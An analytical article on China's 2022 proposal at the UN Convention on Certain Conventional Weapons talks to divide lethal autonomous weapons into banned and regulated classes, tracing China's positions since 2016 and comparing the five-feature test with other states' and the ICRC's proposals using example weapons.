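# China's proposal to divide autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones

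## The Geneva talks and China's position before 2022

In July 2022 China asked a United Nations expert group in Geneva to consider sorting autonomous weapons into two categories, "unacceptable" and "acceptable". States would work towards a legal instrument prohibiting the unacceptable ones, and each country would choose its own measures to regulate the acceptable ones.

The official text, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), is three pages long and dated 9 August, though China (2022) had circulated a version in July. It drew notice mainly because it came from China, whereas most of the pressure for a ban on autonomous weapons has come from states that are unlikely to field them first. Wareham (2018) described the major powers' positions in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that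 wants a ban. At the April 2018 session of the Geneva talks, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not among them.

### The Convention and the consensus rule

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose bans and restrictions are in five separate protocols. These cover landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. The parties can add more protocols, so a sixth is the obvious legal form for a rule on autonomous weapons.

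Another reason for governments to like this forum was that the Convention's parties decide by consensus, while the UN General Assembly decides by majority. "A single objecting nation" can therefore block a mandate or a decision, according to VCDNP (2018), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. States use this power over small matters as well as large ones. The 2019 talks were cut from ten days to seven because Russia insisted, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The number of supporters is thus a poor guide to whether a proposal like China's will pass, since one military power can block a text that a hundred states support. China can also block any other state's text.

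The parties held informal meetings on the subject from 2014 and set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The group first met in November 2017. Any party can attend, along with UN agencies, registered non-governmental organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Wareham counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session.

The group's original mandate, quoted in Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". In 2019 the parties added the task of considering, clarifying and possibly developing the rules that apply. The group does not make law, and whatever it agrees goes to the parties' annual meeting and, every fifth year, to a Review Conference.

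### What the states disagree about

The group has agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). IHL requires whoever plans an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions to spare civilians. Participants disagree about whether existing law is enough. Bruun reports that in 2021 Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that IHL requires value judgements that people cannot hand to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines might improve compliance.

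There is also the awkward fact that states have never settled what a LAWS is. It helps to separate three kinds of weapon that public debate tends to run together:

- A person steers and fires a *remote-controlled* weapon from a distance, as with an armed drone whose pilot picks the target on a screen.
- An *automatic* weapon reacts to a fixed trigger in a fixed way, as a landmine does when somebody steps on it.
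- An *autonomous* weapon takes in information about its surroundings and works out, within the task people gave it, what to attack and when.

It is unclear which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists mines among the weapons with autonomous functions because they operate on their own once armed. France told the group in April 2018 that LAWS do not exist yet and that the term excludes both automated and remote-controlled systems. At an earlier session, a French officer, Patrick Bezombes, had proposed four levels: teleoperated, supervised, semi-autonomous and autonomous. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3* summarises his view that many countries were already developing and deploying the first three, so the group should concentrate on the last. By December 2025, the group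 had a provisional formula, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), based on a system's ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

The definition matters because it determines which weapons a rule would cover. If "LAWS" includes every weapon that can select a target, a total ban would cover missile defences that navies and armies already rely on, and the states that own them would refuse it. A ban limited to science-fiction machines would be easy to agree on but would change nothing. Under a *two-tier approach*, states avoid this problem by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

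Others had proposed dividing autonomous weapons before China did. In 2021 the group's chair, drawing on a French–German proposal, suggested prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could separate the two by degree of autonomy, and others disliked the idea of sorting weapons at all. *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak, 2018), a record of the April 2018 debate, reports that Russia wanted to avoid a split between good and bad weapons and that the United States warned against deciding in the abstract which are which.

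### China's 2016 paper

China presented an early position to the Convention's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). The paper is surprisingly critical of the weapons compared with China's later papers. China called it doubtful that a LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians, and said such a system is "incapable of proportionate decisions". It also expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable, and thought these weapons would make wars more frequent by lowering the threshold and cost of war. Many states review the legality of new weapons before adopting them, but China considered this insufficient because the reviews differ from country to country and are not binding.

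To fill the gap, China supported a legally binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the Convention's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The same limit to use reappeared in 2018. The laser protocol, adopted in 1995, is consistent with this limit because it forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind, but not to develop or produce them.

The 2016 paper does not define autonomous weapons. China called a definition "the precondition and basis" for everything else but left it to the group to agree on one. It listed what the discussion should cover, including how automation, autonomy and remote control differ, and was still asking the group to separate these in 2022. It refused to use "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners favoured, in place of a definition because it considered the phrase too vague.

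### April 2018: a definition and a call for a ban

China's position paper for the April 2018 session, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7, described LAWS by five features: lethality, autonomy throughout the task, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect, and evolution, meaning that the device learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. The analyst Elsa Kania quoted the list within days in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Pytlak's record of the debate agrees, reporting that China told the meeting that any definition of LAWS should include all five.

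In 2016 China feared that LAWS would kill indiscriminately. In 2018 its definition of LAWS included indiscriminate killing, so a weapon that could tell a soldier from a civilian fell outside the definition instead of answering the concern. Kania noted at the time that, on China's wording, a highly autonomous weapon would not count as a LAWS if it had a little human involvement and some ability to distinguish targets, or if it had a failsafe for shutting it down. Kania also found a much broader notion in the Chinese military's own dictionary of terms, which in 2011 defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The military's definition thus includes the ability to distinguish targets, which disqualifies a weapon from being a LAWS under the diplomats' definition.

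Kania suspected that the definition was deliberately narrow, and wrote of a "strategic ambiguity" that would let China side with the states that wanted a ban, put pressure on the United States, whose public is more sensitive to the issue, and keep building autonomous weapons. A 2023 article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, quoted in the post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, also says that the definition sets a very high threshold, but the Chinese delegates interviewed for the article did not regard it as narrow. Some other states also proposed demanding criteria. Italy and Bulgaria wanted the group to look only at fully autonomous weapons, and Belgium brought up total autonomy and some form of stop button. Switzerland disagreed, and thought that weapons with an off switch should still be discussed. China's list still seems the most demanding of those in Pytlak's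 record, because it combines conditions that other states mentioned one or two at a time. That combination limits which weapons the definition could cover, whatever the delegates believed.

On 13 April, the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation went further than its paper. It announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" (quoted by Kania). The campaigners were pleased and asked exactly what this covered. China replied that it supported banning the use of such weapons, but not their development or production. The campaign still added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew that week from 22 to 26. In a statement the same day, Human Rights Watch (2018) welcomed the call as a first but noted China's qualification. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress,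 still attaches a note about the qualification to China's entry in its table of state positions.

The delegation's statement was less new than its reception suggests, since China had already supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons in 2016. The statement added the explicit aim of a ban and a readiness to negotiate and conclude one. It is hard to reconcile with China's position paper from the same week, which, according to Kania, dropped the 2016 support for a protocol and referred only to giving "full consideration" to how general legal norms apply. Either the delegation's instructions changed within days or the paper was never the whole position, and the public record does not show which.

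A ban on use alone would leave a state free to design, test and stockpile the weapon, and other states would have to trust it not to use the stockpile in a war. Kania pointed out that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest did not strictly contradict China's position, since it was a form of development, which China had exempted. But it does show how little the ban would have restricted China in peacetime.

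It might not have constrained China much in wartime either. Kania, who did not take Chinese intentions on trust, thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use weapons it could not control, because its command culture favours centralised control and it is reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom. If so, China could sincerely renounce uncontrollable weapons while giving up almost nothing.

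### December 2021: rules for military AI in general

China presented its next major paper at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers military uses of artificial intelligence as a whole. It does not mention LAWS or propose a ban. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called it the country's first proposal to regulate military AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). Presenting it in Geneva, Li said that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. China had kept development out of the ban it proposed in 2018, but in 2021 it called for self-restraint in development.

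Much of the paper is general diplomatic language about shared benefits and not seeking hegemony, but the passages on technology and risk are more specific. Weapon systems "must be under human control", and states must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. There should be human-machine interaction over a weapon's whole life cycle, and humans should bear the final responsibility. States should apply "tiered and categorized regulation" and avoid using immature technology that might cause serious harm. These passages describe how a responsible state would handle the weapons it has, but they do not identify any weapons that states may not have.

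### The change in 2022

The 2022 paper combined the two earlier ones. China took the five features of the unacceptable class almost word for word from its April 2018 paper. It described the acceptable class in the language of December 2021: human control, suspension at any time, tiered and categorised regulation, and interaction throughout the life cycle. As in 2016, it used the blinding laser protocol as the model for the prohibition. It wrote of prohibiting the weapon systems themselves and dropped the 2018 proviso about use, although a treaty copied from the laser protocol would still not ban development. China has continued to support a binding instrument since then, but with less urgency. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted negotiations "when the conditions are mature".

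China described the five features in nearly the same words in 2018 and 2022 but used them for different purposes. In 2018 they defined a LAWS, and a weapon that lacked them was, in China's view, no concern of the expert group. In 2022 they defined only the weapons that states should ban. China added that the new classification would not hamper further discussion of what a LAWS is, so it did not formally give up the old definition. The change affects, for example, a highly autonomous drone that stays under human control, complies with IHL and stops when its operators tell it to. The 2018 paper excluded such a drone from the discussion, while the 2022 paper classifies it as an acceptable autonomous weapon that states are supposed to regulate.

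## How the 2022 paper sorts a weapon

A reader can turn the 2022 paper into a three-step test for classifying a weapon, although China did not write it as one. The reader first asks whether the proposal covers the weapon, and then whether the weapon has the five features of an unacceptable system. If it does not, the reader asks whether it meets the conditions for an acceptable one.

Sorting a weapon under the 2022 paper requires a close reading of English wording that may not be exact. China marked the July version as an unofficial translation, and the official UN document repeats it, including the misprint "Parities" for "Parties". Where a weapon's classification depends on a single word, such as "terminate" instead of "suspend", the Chinese delegation may have meant something looser.

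### Whether the proposal covers the weapon

China wants the expert group to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload" that use their autonomy in the *killing chain*, the steps from noticing a target to attacking it. China says a drone that collects intelligence, for example, raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is.

The reconnaissance drone example fits badly with the rest of the paper, because China also lists observation as a link in the killing chain. An unarmed drone falls outside the proposal because it has no lethal payload. But it might find a tank and send the position to a missile battery that fires automatically. The drone's autonomy is then in the killing chain if the drone and the battery count as one system, and China gives no rule for deciding where a system ends.

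Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reports that on 25 July 2022 Canada questioned the test's emphasis on lethality, worrying that it could allow non-lethal weapons. China replied that this was not a problem because the five features belong together and none should be singled out. China seems to concede Canada's point here, because if the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it does not cover an uncontrollable machine that only stuns people.

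*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the more basic objection that lethality depends mostly on how people use an object, and that even a household hammer can be lethal. China partly avoids this objection by looking at the payload, which is part of a weapon's design, but it does not say how large a payload is "sufficient".

China also asks the group to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. Neither distinction affects whether a weapon is classed as acceptable or unacceptable, so a munition that targets radar stations goes through the same test as one that targets infantry.

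### The five features

China gives five "basic characteristics" of an unacceptable system:

1. *Lethality*: the system has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. *Autonomy*: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. *Impossibility of termination*: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. *Indiscriminate killing*: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
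5. *Evolution*: the device learns on its own from its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

Most of these features are more demanding than their names suggest. Because of the word "entire", a weapon lacks autonomy in China's sense if an operator approves the target halfway through, even if it does everything else alone. It is also unclear when the task begins. Elsewhere in the paper China mentions missions that humans assign, so giving the order presumably does not count as intervention, since otherwise no weapon could have this feature.

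"No way" to terminate the operation is a strict condition too. A munition that destroys itself after half an hour, or runs out of fuel, arguably does terminate, although nobody can call it back. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slightly different 2018 wording, which referred to terminating "the device". If stopping "the operation" is enough, a weapon might not meet the condition because its operators can call off the attack, even if the machine keeps flying.

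China's wording for indiscriminate killing fits a machine that does not select targets at all. It does not cover a machine that selects them badly. A weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank one time in ten is dangerous, but it does not kill regardless of target.

A weapon whose software stays fixed after deployment does not meet the evolution criterion, however strangely it behaves in combat. If a weapon does learn in the field, someone has to decide whose expectations it exceeded, and by how much. China partly admits this difficulty by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". Until states agree on such criteria, nobody can apply either feature with much confidence.

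### Whether a weapon needs all five

In paragraph 11, China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" these five. In paragraph 12, it proposes a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics".

One way to reconcile the two is to treat the features as typical of an unacceptable system, and a weapon with all five as the clearest case. A weapon with three or four might then be unacceptable as well, although China has not proposed a treaty for it. Another reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, and "not limited to" means that states may add to the list. Oddly, adding a sixth feature could then only narrow the ban, because a weapon would need that feature too.

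The stricter reading, that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, has better support. China presented the features as a package when it explained the paper in July 2022. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, reads them the same way in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) and reports that China still required all five through the 2025 sessions.

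Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) surveyed Chinese official, military and academic writing and found a "strategic use of ambiguity" that balances international cooperation against national security. But that survey is about the debate inside China. The mismatch between the two paragraphs could also be the result of poor drafting.

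### What makes a system acceptable

China allows acceptable systems "a high degree of autonomy" if they are "always under human control". By control it means that people can use the system in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend it at any time, and that the system complies with IHL. Its acceptable class therefore differs from what France and Germany had suggested, which was roughly to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partly autonomous ones.

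Under these conditions, a drone could find, choose and attack a target by itself while an operator watched, and still be acceptable if the operator could have stopped it and the attack was lawful. In his Lieber Institute article, Mako likens this to "on the loop" supervision, in which a person can interrupt the weapon but does not have to approve each target.

The usefulness of such supervision depends on how much time and information the operator has. According to Bode and colleagues, operators of existing systems often have only a time-limited veto, and in air defence their role has become both minimal and more complex. They say that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system reaches its decisions, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes. China's conditions include none of these requirements, unless "manageable" covers them.

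Under the IHL condition, the same drone could be acceptable over the open sea and unacceptable over a city, because whether an attack is proportionate depends on the place and the target as well as the machine. China does say that regulation should vary with the scenario and the degree of autonomy, but a state still could not certify a model as acceptable for every use.

### Weapons that fall between the classes

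Some weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the proposal. One example is a *loitering munition*, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose it has no data link, so nobody can recall it after launch, but it reliably distinguishes tanks from tractors and its software never changes. The proposed ban does not cover it, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves. But it is not acceptable either, because humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

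Other weapons also fall between the two classes. If each feature is either present or absent, a weapon with a lethal payload can have the other four in 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The ban covers only the combination in which all four are present. An acceptable weapon must not be totally autonomous in China's sense, impossible to terminate or indiscriminate in its killing. China does not mention evolution among the conditions for acceptability, so at most two combinations qualify, one with evolution and one without. The other 13 do not clearly belong to either class. Nobody is likely to build some of them, so 13 out of 16 is not an estimate of the share of real weapons in the gap.

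China may have meant "acceptable" to include everything that it does not want to ban. Mako reads the proposal this way in his Lieber Institute article, where he says that any weapon lacking one of the five features may be autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. However, the 2022 paper does not use the word "appropriate", and its phrase "always under human control" is stricter. One could just as well argue that any weapon that fails the conditions for acceptability is unacceptable, since China wants states to prohibit one part and regulate the other, and mentions no third part. But this reading would ban far more weapons and contradict China's insistence that an unacceptable weapon have all five features. Mako is probably right about the practical effect, because a weapon that no treaty bans remains legal unless existing law forbids it.

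### Five example weapons

The table below uses the stricter reading, under which a weapon is banned only if it has all five features. It also assumes that the ship's gun and both loitering munitions can distinguish targets well enough for their users to comply with IHL.

| Weapon | Features present | Result | Does it depend on interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No lethal payload | Outside the proposal | No, unless the drone and a weapon it guides count as one system |
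| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Lethality, perhaps autonomy | Acceptable, or outside the proposal | Yes: is it "automatic" or "autonomous", and can the crew stop it in time? |
| Loitering munition that its operator can recall | Lethality | Acceptable | Slightly: does "at any time" include the final dive? |
| The same munition without a data link | Lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination | Neither banned nor clearly acceptable | Yes: does "acceptable" include everything outside the ban? |
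| Armed drone that learns in the field and that nobody can stop | Lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, perhaps evolution | Banned only if it also kills indiscriminately | Yes: what "exceeds human expectations", and what is indiscriminate? |

Navies would care most about the ship's gun. The American Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles at close range, is one such gun, and Bode and colleagues report that US delegates have presented it as a model of appropriate human-machine interaction. China's test would probably not class it as unacceptable, because the crew can switch it off. With a missile seconds away, though, the crew's main decision is whether to switch it on.

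The two loitering munitions might be the same weapon ten minutes apart, because nobody can recall a munition once an enemy jams its radio link. China does not say whether it must then turn back, destroy itself or carry on. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which kind a munition is. Bode and colleagues recount that in March 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. The researchers consider it difficult to verify whether the munition was in a fully autonomous mode.

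A learning drone that develops beyond its makers' expectations and does not respond to stop commands has four of the five features if it attacks only soldiers, so the ban does not apply to it. This is surprising, because such a weapon sounds like something a ban should cover.

### What each class would mean for a state

China says only that the international community "could consider" the ban. For acceptable systems it supports "necessary risk mitigation measures" and "tiered and categorized regulation", but it does not say how many tiers to have or what would place a weapon in each. Each country would settle these details for itself and exchange experience with others through case studies and scenario workshops.

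China says states that develop acceptable systems should restrain their own research and development, keep necessary human-machine interaction throughout a system's life cycle, and train the people who build and use it. It also wants the international community to consider ethical norms "as a priority". It proposes no inspections or reporting, so each government would judge its own compliance. Mako notes that China must already review the legality of new weapons, as a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and that it reveals very little about how it does so. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still proposing tiers in April 2025. It added a system of testing and assessment based on risk levels, but again left the legal rules to each country.

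### China's reasons and the laser precedent

China defends the narrow ban mainly on grounds of self-defence. It argues that a weapon with autonomous functions at some links of the killing chain does not necessarily kill indiscriminately, so a general prohibition might weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. The technology is also dual-use, needed by both civilians and armies. China expects that broader discussion of it in the group will raise more disagreements and make any outcome harder to reach. This last point is hard to dismiss because the group decides by consensus.

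The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons fits this argument. It was pre-emptive, as Bode and colleagues point out, and it banned one use of a technology that armies and civilians wanted to keep. States may still use lasers to measure distances or mark targets. China would like to treat autonomy the same way, by banning a small, repugnant class of weapons early and leaving the rest of the technology alone.

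But the laser protocol identifies its weapon by one feature, a design intended to blind permanently, whereas China requires five features and admits that two of them need better criteria. China's reasons also do not obviously require all five. Impossibility of termination might be too broad on its own, because it could cover torpedoes and homing missiles that nobody can recall, so there is a case for combining it with another feature. It is harder to see what evolution adds, because a machine that kills everybody it meets, without human control and with no way to stop it, is just as objectionable if its software stays the same.

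### Whether the banned class is nearly empty

The most common criticism is that hardly any weapon would have all five features. Bode and colleagues call the threshold "extremely high", and Mako says that China has drawn "a remarkably narrow line" that leaves out many capabilities China is developing. Bode and colleagues mention Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets, but these abilities fall far short of the banned class. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* makes the milder criticism that China's focus on full autonomy leaves weapons with less autonomy unaddressed.

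Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* finds it highly unlikely that any state would develop weapons it could not predict. The paper is discussing a 2011 British definition, under which a system's individual actions might be unpredictable. The argument applies even more strongly to China's unacceptable class, which requires a weapon that exceeds expectations and that its owner cannot stop.

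The ban would also add little to existing law, because IHL already prohibits weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Acheson reports that in the July 2022 debate Canada objected to a European proposal on similar grounds, arguing that states are already obliged not to use weapons that cannot comply with IHL, so a promise not to use them is no new commitment. This objection applies to China's proposal too, because every weapon in the banned class kills indiscriminately by definition. A treaty could still add something, such as a ban on transfers like the one in the laser protocol, or a clear rule so that states don't have to argue about each weapon separately.

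Chinese delegates have replied to the charge of narrowness in interviews, though not in an official paper. The interviews appear in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), the journal article that the post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes. The delegates expected that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Qiao-Franco and Bode were not persuaded and describe China's understanding of LAWS as narrow. Both also worked on the article by Bode and colleagues, so the two publications should not count as independent assessments.

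The delegates were defending the 2018 definition of LAWS, but their reply also applies to the 2022 paper because the features barely changed. It answers only part of the criticism. An American weapon without human oversight would have autonomy in China's sense, but the ban would not cover it unless it was also impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve. Bode and colleagues think that China worries mainly about more advanced states using these weapons to start wars or pursue hegemony, and that a ban could help restrain its adversaries. If that is the aim, the five features are poorly suited to it, because they would exempt American weapons as readily as Chinese ones.

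## How the same weapons fare under other proposals

In 2022 states submitted ten written proposals on autonomous weapons to the expert group. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, who lists them in the institute's yearbook, found that most states could by then accept a two-tier approach as one way forward. But they disagreed about which weapons to ban, so another proposal may ban a weapon that China's would accept.

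### What triggers each ban

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed in their *Working paper* (2022) to outlaw lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The word "completely" makes this ban narrow, perhaps nearly as narrow as China's. If an officer orders a launch, the weapon is arguably within a chain of command whatever it does afterwards. Acheson reports that Canada took the view that control over a system's whole life cycle does not necessarily mean control in real time. On that view, even fewer weapons are completely outside human control.

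Eleven states, including the Philippines, Argentina and six other Latin American countries, sponsored a draft treaty called *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). It would ban an autonomous weapon only if its autonomous functions are designed for attacks "outside meaningful human control" and its use also conflicts with the principles of IHL or "the dictates of public conscience". Meaningful human control includes the ability to supervise the weapon effectively and to deactivate it or abort its operation.

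Read literally, the "and" means the draft would not ban an uncontrollable weapon that complies with the law and does not offend the public conscience. The sponsors may have meant "or", since elsewhere they require control over every weapon with autonomy. Still, China was not alone in drafting a ban that applies only to weapons that meet all of its conditions.

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States start instead from weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They proposed a set of voluntary *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) and a year later turned much of it into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under Article 1, states must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to conduct attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which its commanders and operators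 would not be responsible. Hardly any government would admit to wanting such a weapon, so a further rule has more effect. It allows states to develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as far as distinction and proportionality require.

The ICRC recommended two bans in May 2021. One covers weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other covers autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", however predictable they are. A weapon would be illegal if it fell under either ban.

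Russia wants no new ban. It told the Convention's parties that existing law applies fully to LAWS and "does not need to be adapted" (Russia, 2024). In July 2022, according to Acheson, its delegation saw no basis in IHL or the principles of humanity for treating these weapons as unique enough to need "restrictive regimes". In a paper submitted that month, Russia pointed to the precautions required by Additional Protocol I, its own 2001 military manual, and legal training for its forces, according to the summary in Anand and Puscas (2023), *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

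Russia is right that an inherently indiscriminate weapon is already unlawful, but that leaves each government to decide alone whether its own weapon is one. The ICRC answered in *Autonomous weapons* (2022), a statement issued after the July session, that states had created the Convention because general principles had not always prevented severe harm from particular weapons. Cuba found it confusing that Russia described an autonomous weapon as operating without any human involvement while expecting a human to be accountable for it. Russia replied that the person who decides to use the weapon is responsible.

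### What the remaining weapons must satisfy

The European conditions for other autonomous weapons matter more than the European ban. They require commanders and operators to understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. Commanders and operators must also set limits of time and place and approve any substantial change to the mission. They must be able to deactivate the system when necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

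The seven European states would commit to developing or using autonomous weapons only when these conditions hold. They would therefore have to give up a weapon that is not banned but fails a condition. China's proposal describes acceptable weapons but does not say that states must give up a weapon that is neither acceptable nor banned.

Draft Protocol VI would close the gap in a similar way, by requiring each party to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy throughout its life cycle, "including by remote or controlled deactivation". Unlike China's proposal, it would also require parties to review a weapon again if self-learning changed its effects or use, keep a register of autonomous weapons, and report every year on their compliance.

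The US-led group asks for less control over the weapon itself and more care from the people using it. The weapon must be reliable enough to direct force at the intended targets. Commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians, taking into account who is likely to be in the area while the weapon operates. States should provide training and controls that operators can easily understand. The group does not require that anyone be able to recall the weapon, though the articles mention self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms as precautions to consider.

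For weapons outside its two bans, the ICRC recommends limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". It would also allow these weapons only in situations without civilians and only against targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the limit on targets with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. The bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object.

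### Whether the rules would bind

The Latin American draft is for a protocol to the Convention, which would bind the states that joined it. The ICRC also wants binding rules, for both the prohibited and the regulated weapons. The European states wrote only that governments should "commit" to the two tiers, and that further work was needed to carry out the commitment at national level. Such wording could appear in a treaty or in a political declaration.

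The US-led articles are not a treaty, though they look like one. Under Article 7 they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". A state that broke Article 1 would be acting illegally only if existing law already forbade what it did. The American delegation had defended this kind of text in July 2022, citing the Montreux Document, a non-binding statement of the law on private military companies. Switzerland thought voluntary measures were useful only as a supplement to binding rules. The sponsors, by then including Estonia, resubmitted the articles in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024).

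### The five weapons

The table applies each test to the five example weapons. As before, the gun and both munitions are assumed to distinguish targets well enough for lawful use. The learning drone is assumed to attack only soldiers. "Allowed" means the weapon could meet the conditions, not that every use of it would be lawful.

| Weapon | China | Seven European states | Draft Protocol VI | US-led draft articles | ICRC |
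|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Acceptable, or outside | Allowed | Allowed if the crew can supervise and stop it | Allowed | Allowed against missiles |
| Loitering munition that its operator can recall | Acceptable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed against tanks, banned against soldiers |
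| The same munition without a data link | Neither banned nor clearly acceptable | Allowed if a link is "technically not feasible" | Probably not banned, but breaches the duty to keep control | Allowed | Doubtful against tanks, banned against soldiers |
| Learning drone that nobody can stop | Not banned | Probably off limits | Breaches the duty to keep control, perhaps banned as well | Probably off limits | Banned |

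The table has no column for Russia because Russia proposes no test of its own. In its view, existing IHL would decide each case, and the gun and both munitions would be lawful wherever their users could comply with that law.

None of these proposals would clearly prohibit the ship's gun. Draft Protocol VI comes closest because it requires effective supervision, which a crew with only a few seconds to react may not be able to provide. The ICRC would have little reason to object, since an incoming missile is military by nature and few civilians are nearby at sea.

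The proposals differ most on the munition without a data link. Under the US-led articles, the test is whether its effects are foreseeable, and a munition that reliably picks out tanks in a limited area for half an hour could pass. Under Draft Protocol VI, the same munition breaches the duty to keep meaningful control, even if every strike is lawful, because its operators cannot stop it. A timer that shuts it down might count as "controlled deactivation", but the definition of control also refers to operators' ability to abort the operation.

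How the European proposal treats these weapons depends on what "technically not feasible" means. The exception seems meant for cases like a jammed radio. It is less clear whether it also covers a weapon built without a radio to save weight or money. If it does, the European condition is weaker than China's requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

China's ban does not cover the learning drone, because the drone spares civilians, but the other proposals are stricter. Under the European and US-led texts, the drone's learning is a problem because a test before deployment is poor evidence about a machine that later behaves unexpectedly. Under Draft Protocol VI, it would also matter whether the drone recognises soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The draft expressly requires this distinction and would ban the drone if it does not make it. The ICRC's proposal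 would ban the drone simply because it attacks soldiers.

### How far China agrees with the others

The other four proposals would also ban any weapon in China's banned class, because such a weapon kills indiscriminately and nobody controls it. But a weapon banned under other proposals can fall outside that class, as the learning drone does. So the disagreement is about how much to prohibit beyond that class.

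China is closer to the Latin American group than to Washington or Moscow on the legal form of the ban. It took as its model the blinding laser protocol, which is legally binding on its parties. Boulanin groups the Chinese and European papers as proposals that support two tiers without expressly calling for a binding instrument. This understates China's position, at least for the banned class, though it describes the European paper well.

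The positions are almost reversed for the regulated class. China leaves the measures to each country, so its proposal sets no common standard that a weapon could fail. Most of the other governments would also leave implementation to each state, but they list what it should include, such as foreseeable behaviour or limits on the area of operation. Even the US-led articles, which create no obligations, give critics more to hold a government to than China's promise of tiered regulation does.

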